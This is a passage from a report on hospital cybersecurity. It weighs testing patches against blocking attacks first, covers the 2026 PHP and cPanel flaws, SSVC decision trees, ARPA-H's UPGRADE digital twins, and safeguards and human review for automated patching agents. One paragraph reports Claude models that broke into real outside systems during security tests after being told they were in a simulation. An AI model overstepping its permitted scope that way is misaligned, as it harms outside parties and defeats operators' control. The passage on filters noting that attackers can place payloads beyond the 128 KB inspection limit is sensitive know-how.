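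The workload is smaller than it appears from these numbers, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into each update. A hospital therefore does not need 1,413 separate tests, although it also can't easily leave out the one fix that causes trouble. Attackers also use only a small fraction of known flaws. According to Google figures cited by Selden, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July, while an average of 18 flaws a month were under active attack from January to August, well under 1% of the number disclosed. A hospital could test most patches at its normal pace and rush only a few, provided it can tell early enough which ones to rush.

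Sharing tests would help with the shortage of equipment. Hospitals that own the same scanner could agree that one of them, or the manufacturer, will test each patch and publish the result. A small hospital could then rely on a test it couldn't afford to run itself. Some OT vendors already do something similar for antivirus software. According to NIST, they test particular versions across their whole product range and give customers instructions for installing them.

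A shared test result would have to list the exact device model, software version and settings, because a hospital with an older version could not safely rely on that result. Someone would also have to pay for the testing and accept responsibility if it missed a fault. Each hospital would still have to check its own alarms and data links, since a test elsewhere cannot show whether a monitor's alarms still reach the nurses' station.

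## The case for blocking the attack first and patching later

A hospital may have time to test a patch properly if staff first block the attacker's route to the flaw, which they can often do within hours. *PHP2Shell* (Fodor, 2026) recommends this approach for a flaw in web servers, with a filter as a stopgap until the patch is installed. Traefik Labs, which published the article, sells such filters.

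Some attacks come too soon after a patch is released for anyone to test it seriously. University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* describes a flaw in WordPress, the website software, that attackers could exploit without a password. A block can be ready before the patch is public. The WordPress security team warned the internet company Cloudflare about this flaw before releasing the patch so that Cloudflare could prepare filters, according to *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* by Molteni, Choi and colleagues.

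### How each measure works

Filtering input at a gateway is often called virtual patching, although it leaves the vulnerable program unchanged. The filter sits between the internet and the server, reads each request and discards those that look like a known attack. For a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, Cloudflare (2026) built a filter that also inspects the server's replies, so it can stop exposed data from leaving. A filter can only block traffic that passes through it, so an intruder already inside a hospital's network may be able to reach the server by another path.

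Closing a port is a cruder way to block an attack. A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts one kind of connection, and a firewall can refuse connections on some ports while leaving others open. In spring 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reported that Singapore's cybersecurity agency told operators who could not patch immediately to restrict four ports or stop the panel's services. Customers would lose access to the control panel, but their websites use other ports and could stay up.

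Operators can also restrict access to people who have logged in. This shuts out anonymous attackers, but not those with a stolen password. The login check has to happen outside the vulnerable program. The cPanel flaw was in the code that manages logins, so cPanel's own login page could not stop attackers. According to *php2shell*, a web developer's account (Deniz, 2026), attackers could trigger one of the PHP flaws on some servers before any of the website's own code ran. A login page written in PHP would not have stopped them on those servers.

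Engineers separate device networks by putting scanners, pumps and monitors on their own part of the network and allowing only listed connections, such as the one from a CT scanner to the image archive. Someone who breaks into an office PC then can't reach the scanner directly, except over a listed connection.

Switching off the vulnerable feature removes the attacker's target. Deniz reports that PHP's maintainers advised site owners to disable a setting that tracks the progress of file uploads, but warned that such measures were not complete fixes. Taking the whole service offline stops every attack that arrives over the network.

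| Measure | What it could break in a hospital | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Genuine requests that resemble an attack, such as a referral with an unusual attachment | Turn off the rule |
| Closed port | Anything else that uses the port, such as a supplier's remote maintenance | Reopen the port |
| Login required | Access for patients, and for devices that cannot log in | Remove the requirement |
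| Separate network | Links between scanners, the image archive and patient records | Restore the old firewall rules; slower if staff have moved or reconfigured devices |
| Feature off | Any work that relies on the feature | Switch it on again, perhaps with a restart |
| Service offline | The whole service | Restart it, then enter whatever staff wrote on paper |

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

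PHP runs nearly 70% of the websites whose programming language can be identified, according to The Straits Times' *What is PHP and why did it take government websites offline?* (2026). Whittaker explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit.

AI models changed that. The security company Calif, working with OpenAI, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one critical flaw, which it reported to PHP's developers on 11 August 2026. Another company, Wiz, found the flaws independently, also with AI, and reported a second on 24 August. According to The Straits Times, Wiz said proving the flaws exploitable took steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve".

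Both flaws were errors in how PHP handles memory. They could let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in, and both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Deniz explains that in one, if a request used up its memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP could keep half-prepared data and use it later. In the other, a badly timed crash could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which the next request would then use.

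For two months OpenAI led a group of maintainers, researchers and security companies that prepared fixes and filters for flaws in PHP, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The group planned to reveal the flaws and release the patches together, and "almost pulled it off," according to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. But on 20 October a report of the flaws leaked on the forum Hacker News, and PHP's developers had to warn users before the patches were out. Cloudflare switched on its filter at 3:02 am UTC on 21 October, according to Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*. The patches arrived that afternoon.

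For several hours, operators had no patch to install. The EU's cybersecurity response team told those who could not apply the fixes to take their sites offline. Finland suspended its public online government services, the Dutch cybersecurity agency shut down its own website, and Oxford City Council's site was unavailable, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that banks in Japan also went offline.

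Clinics were among the organisations that switched off their websites, according to the German trade article *PHP-Lücken* (2026). Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that Charité, Berlin's university hospital, also took services offline. Greig does not say which services, or mention any effect on treatment.

Neither Xinhua nor Greig reports when the sites reopened or how much the shutdowns cost. A site that closed on Wednesday morning and waited for the patch would have been down until at least the afternoon, and longer if its operator had many servers to update. Deniz describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours, helped by an up-to-date list of the PHP version on each server.

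Whether the shutdowns were worth it is still disputed. Constantin reported that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. In *Weekly Update 527*, Hunt (2026) doubts that precautions alone explain the mild outcome, because huge numbers of neglected sites had no protection and attackers would have broken into them if the flaws had been easy to exploit.

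Hunt's argument is good evidence that the flaws were hard to exploit in bulk that week, but weaker evidence about an important target, on which a skilled attacker might spend days. According to Deniz, a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server set up as a contest with a $2,000 Bitcoin prize, and then published the method. The calm may not have lasted either, since the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) refers to a new attack that "ravages servers". Operators on 21 October could not have known how hard the flaws would be to exploit. Closing a council website for a day was a precaution that caused little disruption, but closing a hospital's records system for a day would have caused far more.

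### How well the blocks hold

The cPanel attacks of April 2026 allow a rough comparison of protected and unprotected servers. rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes week 1* (2026) reports that servers with defences in place before the evening of 29 April saw attempted attacks but none of the later stages, in which an intruder does damage. The destructive attacks hit servers that did not yet have the defences. Attempts peaked on 1 May, when the filters were in place almost everywhere and few attempts led to damage.

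This is encouraging, but the servers weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and those that got their defences late may have differed in other ways. The attacks were also mostly crude and repetitive, which makes them easier to filter. A filter can only block attacks it recognises, so attackers can try to disguise them. Cloudflare was confident enough in its PHP filter to hold a public contest to get past it, and Deniz reports that someone succeeded.

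Some of the weakness comes from limits on how much of a request a filter reads. Cloudflare inspects up to the first 128 KB for its largest customers and less for others, so an attacker may be able to put the harmful part after that point. Companies that supply filters do not present them as a substitute for patching. Cloudflare's technology chief called the PHP filter a "STOPGAP only", according to The Straits Times' *Government websites go dark as vulnerabilities in programming language send shudder* (2026), and Wordfence tells customers in *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) that a firewall rule does not replace the WordPress update.

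Defenders can't block attacks on a specific flaw until they know about it. Hosting companies took cPanel offline on 28 April, but one of them had seen attempts to exploit the flaw as early as 23 February, according to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). Patching at once would have been just as late. Network separation can help before a flaw is known, because it limits where an intruder can go whichever flaw they used to get in. However, the cPanel and PHP evidence comes from web servers and does not measure how well separation works in a hospital, where staff move portable devices between wards and suppliers need their own connections.

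### When a temporary block becomes permanent

Blocking an attack first can evidently go together with prompt patching, although critics worry that a filter makes the patch feel less urgent. More than 98% of cPanel servers had the update by the time of the company's public statement, cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940*, even though cPanel was also offering mitigations to those who could not update at once. Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026) estimates that one in five sites affected by the WordPress flaw still had not installed the fix five weeks after the flaw became public. That figure doesn't show that filters caused the delay, because many of those sites may have had no filter and no one maintaining them.

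A hospital can reduce the risk by giving each block an owner and an end date, and by booking the patch test before the block goes in. If the date passes, someone has to renew the block and say why. This takes little effort, but it depends on the hospital keeping a list of its temporary measures, and many hospitals already struggle to keep a list of their devices.

For some equipment there may be no later patch. PHP's developers released full updates only for version 8.2 and newer, plus minimal source-code fixes for three older versions. Roughly half of all PHP websites run older versions, according to a researcher quoted by Greig. The same problem affects a hospital scanner that has ten years of use left but runs an operating system that no longer receives patches. The block then has to work for years, against attacks nobody had seen when engineers set it up, and it needs its own regular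 tests.

### How much checking a block needs

Blocking an attack can interrupt care just as a bad patch can. The antivirus scan that interrupted a heart procedure in 2016 did so by cutting a program off from live readings. Filters can make similar mistakes on a much larger scale. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare tried to increase how much of each request its filters read, to a maximum of 1 MB, for all customers automatically. Existing rules began flagging far more harmless traffic as attacks, which affected customers' websites, and the company restored the old limit.

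Suppose a hospital disconnects its only CT scanner from the network because of a flaw in the scanner's software. The scanner still works, but its images no longer reach the archive, so a specialist at another hospital cannot see whether a stroke patient has a bleed in the brain. Staff might be able to carry the images on a disc, but only if the scanner can write one and there is a specialist in the building. The scanner may also stop receiving its patient list from the records system, so a radiographer has to type in each name and could attach a scan to the wrong person. A check that the scanner switches on and takes images would not detect these problems.

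The hospital therefore needs to test that the block is harmless, but this test can be narrower than the one for a patch. A firewall rule outside the scanner changes none of the scanner's code, so staff have to check its connections but not its radiation dose or image quality. Many filters and firewalls can first run in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. A day of those records will reveal most of the everyday connections but will miss one that the scanner uses once a month. Switching off a feature inside the device changes how the device itself works, so the hospital should ask the manufacturer first, as it would with a patch.

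Staff also need to know whether the block works. If attack code is available, they can run it against a spare machine behind the filter, but a blocked attempt shows only that the filter stops that version of the attack.

These checks take time, which weakens the claim that hospitals can block an attack within hours. However, hospitals can do much of the work before a flaw is discovered. A hospital can rehearse disconnecting its scanners on a quiet Sunday, find out which links fail and arrange another way to send urgent images, whereas it cannot test a patch that does not exist yet. The same rehearsal applies to many different flaws, though filters written for a particular flaw still need a fresh check.

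Someone on duty must also be able to lift the block quickly. If images stop arriving at 3 am, the radiographer needs to reach a person with the authority to reconnect the scanner, even though the flaw is still unpatched.

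## The case for letting machines act alone only where the risk is low

Some engineers would have every gate require more evidence when a machine's action could do more harm or would be harder to undo. Staff can reconnect a scanner with one phone call if they reach the right person, but they cannot reverse a wrong dose. Under this rule, an office laptop could install a signed update overnight unsupervised, while a change to a ventilator would wait for tests and a named person's approval.

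*An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to hospitals. Software would watch the network, recognise attacks and recommend responses. Operators would keep the power to approve, change or overrule any response with a large effect, because isolating a machine to stop an attack can also interrupt a treatment. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) describes a similar division of work for patches. Software will test fixes in an emulated hospital, and staff will give final approval on a dashboard.

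The best argument for this approach is that checking every patch takes more staff and equipment than hospitals have. An engineer who no longer approves laptop updates one by one has more time to check patches for infusion pumps. Testing everything would spread the same effort over every machine, while patching immediately would skip most of the checks, even on machines attached to patients.

An action that is easy to reverse can still do serious harm. A technician can reconnect an isolated heart monitor in a minute, but if the patient's heart stopped during that minute, the nurses' station would have received no alarm. The risk depends on how much harm can happen before someone notices the mistake and reverses it. It also depends on how many machines are affected. A bad update that would be a nuisance on one laptop becomes a crisis on 4,000, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, so automated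 systems should be allowed to act alone on only a few machines at a time, with a staged rollout to the rest.

### A gate for each action and system

The table below applies the principle to five actions on three kinds of system. Steps marked with an asterisk are illustrations with no published source. The others come from the organisations and researchers named beside them.

| Action | Office computer | Records server | Bedside device |
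|---|---|---|---|
| **Report a flaw** | Evidence: a scan result.\* Approval: none.\* | Evidence: a scan outside busy hours.\* Approval: none.\* | Evidence: network traffic, observed passively as Galois does. Approval: none.\* |
| **Block traffic** | Evidence: a match with a known attack.\* Approval: none, but the block expires after a day.\* | Evidence: a trial in record-only mode.\* Approval: an operator, if the effect is large, as Rawat and colleagues propose. | Evidence: a check against a network model that critical functions survive, as Galois proposes. Approval: a biomedical engineer.\* |
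| **Isolate the machine** | Evidence: signs of a break-in.\* Approval: none, but the user gets a message.\* | Evidence: signs of a break-in, and a working fallback for staff.\* Approval: an operator, as Rawat and colleagues propose. | Evidence: confirmation that the device works alone and that someone is watching the patient.\* Approval: an operator, as Rawat and colleagues propose, and the nurse in charge.\* |
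| **Install a vendor's patch** | Evidence: a valid signature.\* Approval: none, in line with the NCSC's advice to turn on automatic updates. | Evidence: up to a week of testing, less in an emergency, as at the Australian agency that Dissanayake and colleagues studied. Approval: the department that loses the server during the restart, as at the same agency. | Evidence: the manufacturer's specific instructions, as ECRI advises, and a bench test of alarms and data links.\* Approval: a biomedical engineer.\* |
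| **Apply a machine-written patch** | Evidence: the attack fails, regression tests pass and a few machines stay healthy.\* Approval: security staff.\* | Evidence: the same, plus a trial on a copy of the server and a rehearsed rollback.\* Approval: the heads of IT and of the affected department.\* | Evidence: the manufacturer's validation, which the FDA requires, and a trial in an emulated hospital, as Vanderbilt University plans. Approval: a person, on the evidence of that trial, as Vanderbilt University plans. |

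Most of the unsourced steps are in the office column and the bottom row. Vendors and hospitals have long installed vendors' patches, but few have let a machine rewrite the software on a live records server, so there is little established practice to copy.

The table works only if someone puts each machine in the right column. The computer that crashed during the heart procedure in 2016 was an ordinary PC running ordinary antivirus software. An inventory tool might well have listed it as an office computer, but it belonged in the bedside column because of how it was used. A hospital would therefore have to classify machines by what staff do with them, and update the list when a laptop moves from the finance office to an operating theatre. Since none of the nine organisations in Kustosch's study tracked the software on all its connected devices, a cautious rule would treat any unclassified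 machine as a bedside device until someone checks.

The table also needs to cover nights, when an attack may be under way and no approver answers the phone. The machine could apply the mildest block that might work, for a fixed period, while it keeps calling people. Isolating a records server for 20 minutes may be tolerable if staff have rehearsed it. For a bedside device, the safer default is probably to leave it connected and block the machines around it.

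### SSVC, a decision tree already in use

Security teams already use a method of this type, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), to decide how urgent a flaw is. SSVC is a family of decision trees in which an analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to one priority. The deadlines in CISA's Directive 26-04 come from a tree of this kind.

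CISA (2022) published a more general decision tree for public bodies and critical infrastructure. The analyst records whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how badly it would affect essential work and public well-being, including through physical injury. The first and last of these have three possible answers and the others have two, so the tree has 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths.

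Each path ends in one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and a variant of it adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders as well. For example, when attackers are using a flaw that gives them total control but that they cannot automate, the decision is Track if an attack would do little harm, Attend if the harm would be medium and Act if it would be high. More senior people are involved when the possible harm is greater, as in the gate table.

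A second tree, in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, is for organisations that install patches. It replaces the question about control with one about exposure, which can be small, controlled or open, and it has four levels of human impact, giving 72 combinations in all. In 42 of them the patch can wait for scheduled maintenance, and in seven the organisation can defer it. Another 20 call for an "out-of-cycle" fix, at the next opportunity and with overtime if necessary. Only three lead to "immediate", and all three require active attacks on a system that is open to the internet or a similar network.

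Blocking an attack can also lower a fix's priority in the tree. Suppose attackers are using an automated attack against a hospital's internet-facing patient portal, and the human impact would be high. The priority is immediate, which CERT/CC defines as putting all resources into the fix and pausing normal operations if necessary. An effective firewall rule could change the exposure from open to controlled, which would lower the priority to out-of-cycle. CERT/CC warns that the lower priority holds only until someone changes the rule.

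SSVC shows that an organisation can turn judgments about harm into a table that staff apply in minutes. Organisations can also assign different priorities to the same answers, to match what CERT/CC calls their risk appetite. But the human-impact question is about harm from an attack, and neither tree has a question about harm from a bad patch. CISA tells analysts to record how hard a fix is to apply, including whether it needs exceptional downtime or conflicts with regulations, but the answer does not change the priority. CERT/CC lists harmful side effects among the things an operator should consider, but leaves the operator to weigh them.

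This matters most for bedside devices. A high human impact makes a patch more urgent under SSVC, but it also calls for more evidence in the gate table. A hospital would need both tables, one to decide how soon to act and the other to decide how much to check. If a ventilator flaw is urgent and its patch is untested, a hospital following both tables would block attacks before they reach the ventilator while it tests the patch.

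Letting software fill in the answers creates another difficulty. CISA's decision tree has no option for "unknown", so an analyst must choose the most reasonable assumption from past events. An experienced analyst may hesitate over a guess about patient harm, but a program that enters "low" because a database field is empty will send the flaw down the wrong branch without flagging the answer as uncertain.

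### UPGRADE and the hospital in software

The largest attempt to supply evidence for the bedside column is UPGRADE (Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense), the research programme mentioned earlier. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US health department agency that funds high-risk medical research, announced the programme in May 2024 and said it would invest more than $50 million. The programme runs for three years in two phases, and only teams that do well enough in the first phase reach the second (ARPA-H, 2024).

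The work has four technical areas. The first is a vulnerability mitigation platform, which hospital staff would use to find, plan and install fixes. The second is a set of digital twins of hospital equipment. Teams in the third and fourth areas study these emulated devices, the third to automate the detection of flaws and the fourth to automate the development of defences against them. The platform is meant to combine the work of all four areas.

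ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* names ten lead organisations and reports an initial commitment of up to $43 million. Four budgets are public, as reported by Northeastern University, Vanderbilt, TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses*, and DAIC's *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (2026).

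| Lead organisation | Planned contribution | Published budget |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University | Digital twins of devices across a whole hospital | Up to $19 million |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | A platform that finds, tracks and fixes flaws, using emulated devices | Up to $12 million |
| Vanderbilt University | A mitigation platform connected to digital twins | Up to $7 million |
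| Siemens Healthineers | Planning and timing of updates, especially for poorly resourced hospitals | $6.9 million for phase one |
| Galois | Changes to networks and devices that block attacks with little effect on care | |
| Aarno Labs | Automatically written fixes with mathematical checks | |
| Trail of Bits | Several different AI-made remedies for each flaw | |
| Red Balloon Security | Tools for unpacking and analysing device software | |
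| Hawksbill | Flaw detection modelled on how expert hackers think | |
| HRL | Flaw detection that imitates expert hackers' working methods | |

The four published budgets total $44.9 million, which is more than the initial commitment to all ten teams, so some may include money for later work.

Building a twin starts with finding out what the hospital has. Galois's software monitors traffic on the live network to work out which devices depend on which others and what normal behaviour looks like. Other teams build emulators, programs that stand in for a device's hardware so that its software, or an imitation of it, can run on an ordinary computer. Vanderbilt University plans to use AI language models to assemble emulators from public source code and user manuals. Northeastern University intends to emulate more than 1,500 pieces of equipment, from infusion pumps to imaging systems, in its first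 12 months.

Suppose the platform finds a flaw in the software that receives images from a CT scanner. It first looks for a fix from the manufacturer. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* gives priority to manufacturers' patches and recommended settings, and reserves the teams' own remedies for the remaining risk. The platform then applies the fix to the twin, where an emulated scanner sends images to an emulated archive. If the images stop arriving, staff reject the fix or try another; otherwise, the platform proposes a time for the real installation. Siemens Healthineers plans to choose that time by simulating patients and staff as well as machines, and to suggest other rooms, equipment or appointments for affected patients.

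Andrew Carney, the programme's manager, described the twin to Hurley as a "gym" in which a hospital could try out changes without owning spare hardware. A hospital with one CT scanner could test a patch on a copy, which would answer one of the strongest objections to testing everything. The tests would mostly require computing time.

ARPA-H's descriptions differ on how much of the work people will do. Its programme page calls the goal an ["autonomous cyber-threat solution"](ARPA-H), while the call for proposals that Hurley quotes uses the term "semi-autonomous".

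ARPA-H's solicitation notice, *Module Announcement; Universal PatchinG and Remediation for Autonomous DEfense (UPGRADE)* (2024), promises protection "without requiring additional personnel or manual effort", but Carney has said that people will make the decisions. Both can be true only if people make each decision very quickly, in which case they may not make it carefully.

The published results so far come from simulated networks. Galois reports that ten teams met at a first hackathon to connect their tools and work on challenge problems. At a second, in Nashville, each problem put a vulnerable device into a simulated rural, mid-sized or large urban hospital. The flaws were real, including some in image processing, file transfer and the exchange of patient records. Galois says its team defended against eight of the nine it faced. The announcement doesn't give other teams' scores or explain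 the ninth case. It also omits the figure a hospital would most want, the number of clinical functions each defence interrupted.

Galois's defences also mostly avoid patching. Its software reconfigures the network to cut attackers off from a vulnerable device, and its partner Kry10 makes a small box that sits in front of the device and filters its traffic. Galois explains that a hospital's own patch could clash with the manufacturer's later updates, and that an old device may have too little documentation for anyone to patch it safely. Galois, one of the teams in the patching programme, has therefore concluded that for many bedside devices a machine should change the network rather than the device.

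### What a twin can miss

ARPA-H says UPGRADE's teams do not have to emulate a device's physical behaviour or copy every device in a hospital, because the programme is about software flaws. Some emulators may include simulated patients. Without a simulated patient, a digital twin could confirm that a patched infusion pump still reports its flow rate to the nurses' station, but not that the motor still delivers that rate.

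Rawat and colleagues built a hospital twin, separate from UPGRADE, that shows the gap clearly. It contains a records system, an image archive, an insulin pump, an MRI scanner and ventilation controls, all running on one computer with 16 GB of memory. The programs standing in for clinical systems typically use 20 to 55 MB each. A program that small can exchange realistic messages, but it is not an MRI scanner's actual software. The researchers list what they left out, including manufacturers' own device software, the timing of real controllers, sensor noise and physical processes such as heat. They still consider the twin detailed enough for testing patches.

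Their test of a patch is narrower than that suggests. Each machine gets an anomaly score between 0 and 1, which combines a score from its logs with a score from its network traffic:

A = 1 − (1 − A_log) × (1 − A_traffic)

A machine with a log score of 0.5 and a traffic score of 0.4 gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The software adds the influence of any compromised neighbours, then treats 0.55 as suspicious and 0.75 as compromised. A patch counts as effective if the machines' total score falls. But a patch that crashed a compromised machine could pass, because a crashed machine sends no suspicious traffic. The rule measures only whether an attack has subsided, so a hospital would need a separate test of whether a patched pump still works.

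Running the real device software would close part of the gap, but it is hard to do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in another paper whose title begins *SoK*, used existing emulation tools to try to fuzz 4,571 pieces of firmware, the software built into a device. Fuzzing means feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. At least one tool could fuzz 1,580 of them (34.5%), but the tests reached only about 10% of the code on average, and many of the reported crashes were false alarms.

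These figures show a risk for UPGRADE but don't predict its results. The firmware came from many kinds of connected device, all built on one family of small chips, and the researchers had no help from manufacturers. UPGRADE's teams have some manufacturers as partners, and checking that a patched device still does its usual work is easier than searching it for unknown flaws. Still, a twin that runs a tenth of a pump's code cannot reveal a regression in the rest. Emulators built from manuals can also miss regressions, because manuals describe what a device should do, and hospital staff may rely on undocumented behavior.

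Models learned from traffic miss anything that did not happen while the software was recording. If a backup server takes over only when the main one fails, a month of traffic without a failure will not include the switch, and a firewall rule verified against that traffic might block it. Twins also go out of date as staff move devices and vendors update them. Brendan Saltaformaggio, who leads the Georgia Tech project, told TechTarget that in a laboratory "I can't recreate that diversity of devices", which is partly why his team is working with three Georgia hospital organisations.

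A failure in the twin is therefore more informative than a pass. If a patch cuts the link between scanner and archive in the twin, it may well do so in the hospital, and staff learn this without risk to anyone. If the patch passes, they have good evidence about network connections but much weaker evidence about doses, alarms and timing. That may be enough for an office computer. For bedside devices, testing in the twin can reduce the number of patches that go to the test bench but can't replace bench testing.

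### A system that can change every machine

The main objection to automated patching at any level of risk is that the patching system becomes the most valuable target in the hospital for attackers. It can reach every machine and has permission to change them, and the machines are set up to accept its changes.

Attackers have exploited trust in software updates before. In June 2017 they took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-accounting program, and used it to deliver NotPetya, malware that scrambled computers' data beyond recovery. NotPetya then spread by itself far outside Ukraine. Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania, lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, according to a 2020 US indictment of six Russian military officers. The attack also supports prompt patching, because NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that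 Microsoft had fixed three months earlier.

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 was harder to detect. Intruders broke into the systems SolarWinds used to build its software and hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program for managing networks. SolarWinds then signed the updates as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, though the intruders exploited far fewer. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a hospital that tested the update for a week could have seen nothing wrong.

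An automated patcher can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests after being told they were in a simulation. A patching agent that practises on a twin before working on the live hospital network could likewise mistake real systems for part of the twin. The passwords and keys it uses in the twin should therefore not work anywhere else.

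Supporters of risk-based automation respond with several safeguards, each against a different kind of failure. The most basic is signed updates, which some medical devices have lacked. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues in Modern Healthcare Systems* (2020) describes a defibrillator that accepted counterfeit firmware and a home monitor for implanted defibrillators that accepted unsigned firmware. A fitness tracker checked only a checksum, a number calculated from the file. Anyone who alters the file can calculate a new checksum but can't forge the signature. Signatures would have stopped these forgeries, but they didn't stop the SolarWinds attack because the malicious update carried a genuine signature.

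Narrow permissions limit the damage when a bad update gets through. The agent that patches office computers doesn't need access to the pumps, and it only needs to install updates from an approved list, not create them. On a network of 4,000 machines, for example, a limit of 50 machines an hour would give staff time to notice a problem before it reached the rest. The systems that grant the agent access must enforce this limit, because an intruder who takes over the agent can remove any limit set inside it.

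A checker that is independent of the patch's writer can catch errors the writer misses. If one AI model writes both a patch and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. The CodeHawk check of Contec's patient monitor update was independent of the vendor. For a case like SolarWinds, the check would have to cover the finished program as well as the source code. A second organisation could build the program from the same source and compare the results, which would expose anything added during the original build.

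Logs and a stop control are for failures that the other safeguards miss. The logs should be kept on a machine that the agent cannot alter, since an intruder may start by erasing them. The twin built by Rawat and colleagues already records events and lets operators start or stop each emulated machine, which provides a basis for this supervision. Stopping an installation on a real device takes more care, because cutting the power to a monitor halfway through an update may leave it unable to start. A stop control should therefore block new installations at once and let those under way finish or roll back. Staff should also practise using it in drills.

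None of these safeguards makes the patching system safe to trust with everything, and each adds software that an attacker can study. But hospitals already run tools with this kind of power, including CrowdStrike's, and refusing automated patching would leave those tools in place. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to divide up permissions than to keep people involved at every step.

### Whether human approval is a real check

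Human approval is the main safeguard in the gate table, and it weakens as the number of requests grows. Suppose a hospital's tools propose 300 changes a day and two engineers split the reviews, with six hours each. They have 2.4 minutes per change, which is barely enough to read what it does, let alone ask a ward about it.

Hospitals have long used software that asks busy people to confirm too many things. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed studies of the warnings doctors see when they prescribe a drug. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the warnings were often irrelevant to the patient. But people who have rightly dismissed 20 warnings in a row are less likely to notice when the next one matters. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved 20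 harmless patches may be tempted to approve the next one without checking it properly.

Prescribing is a different task, so these figures don't measure how often patch reviewers would miss a fault. A closer comparison is the developers who were more willing to adopt a patch, even a wrong one, if it came from a specialised security tool. People can also approve an update without really reviewing it when they are under no time pressure, as when the hospital worker in Kustosch's study accepted an on-screen prompt and started an update that ran for hours.

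The gate table is a partial remedy. If 270 of the 300 daily changes affect office computers and go through automatically, the two engineers have 24 minutes for each of the remaining 30. They could use that time to look at the result from the twin, read the manufacturer's notes and call the ward, which would make their approval of the high-risk changes worth having. But nobody looks at the 270, so a bedside machine wrongly listed as an office computer gets no human check.

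Hospitals can also decide in advance which patches a machine may install on its own. A committee of engineers and clinicians could approve a rule, such as "install signed browser updates on ward workstations between 2 and 4 am, five at a time", and review it every few months. This would replace thousands of hurried decisions with one careful one, but the machine would apply the rule to patches the committee had never seen.

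A hospital can measure whether reviewers are paying attention. It could add a few deliberately faulty patches to the queue, in the twin and never on the live network, and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers approve most of the faulty patches, the hospital should send them fewer patches or give them better evidence. Until the results improve, it should not count their approval as a safeguard for any device attached to a patient.

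## How soon attackers strike, and what an attack does to patients

While a reviewer studies a patch, the flaw remains unfixed. The harm from that delay depends on how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw before the patch is installed, and on what happens to patients if they do.

### How soon the attacks begin

The best-known figure is the average time to exploit from Google, which owns the security company Mandiant. Google counts from the release of the patch rather than the flaw's disclosure. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* takes this to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

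An average alone cannot establish that. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws three days after each is patched, and a tenth 97 days before its patch. The average is −7 days, but an operator who installed each patch within two days would have fixed nine of the ten flaws before attackers used them. Google's choice of cases may also matter, because Mandiant draws the report's figures from its own investigations of targeted attacks, and intruders who pick their victims carefully probably use more zero-days than ordinary criminals do.

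The security company CrowdSec collects reports from about 500,000 working servers that run its free detection software. Its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. Of these, 36% came under attack within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. Rapid7, another security company, got a similar result for the third quarter of 2026, when 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's figures show when attempts begin, whether or not they succeed. Its servers also need a rule for each new flaw before they can detect attacks on it, and CrowdSec presumably writes rules first for the flaws it expects attackers to use.

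Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, reports a very different number in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*. Across 1,656 flaws in the KEV catalogue, the median time from a flaw's publication to confirmation that it had been exploited was 272 days. Only 23% of the flaws reached the catalogue within a week, and 47% took more than a year.

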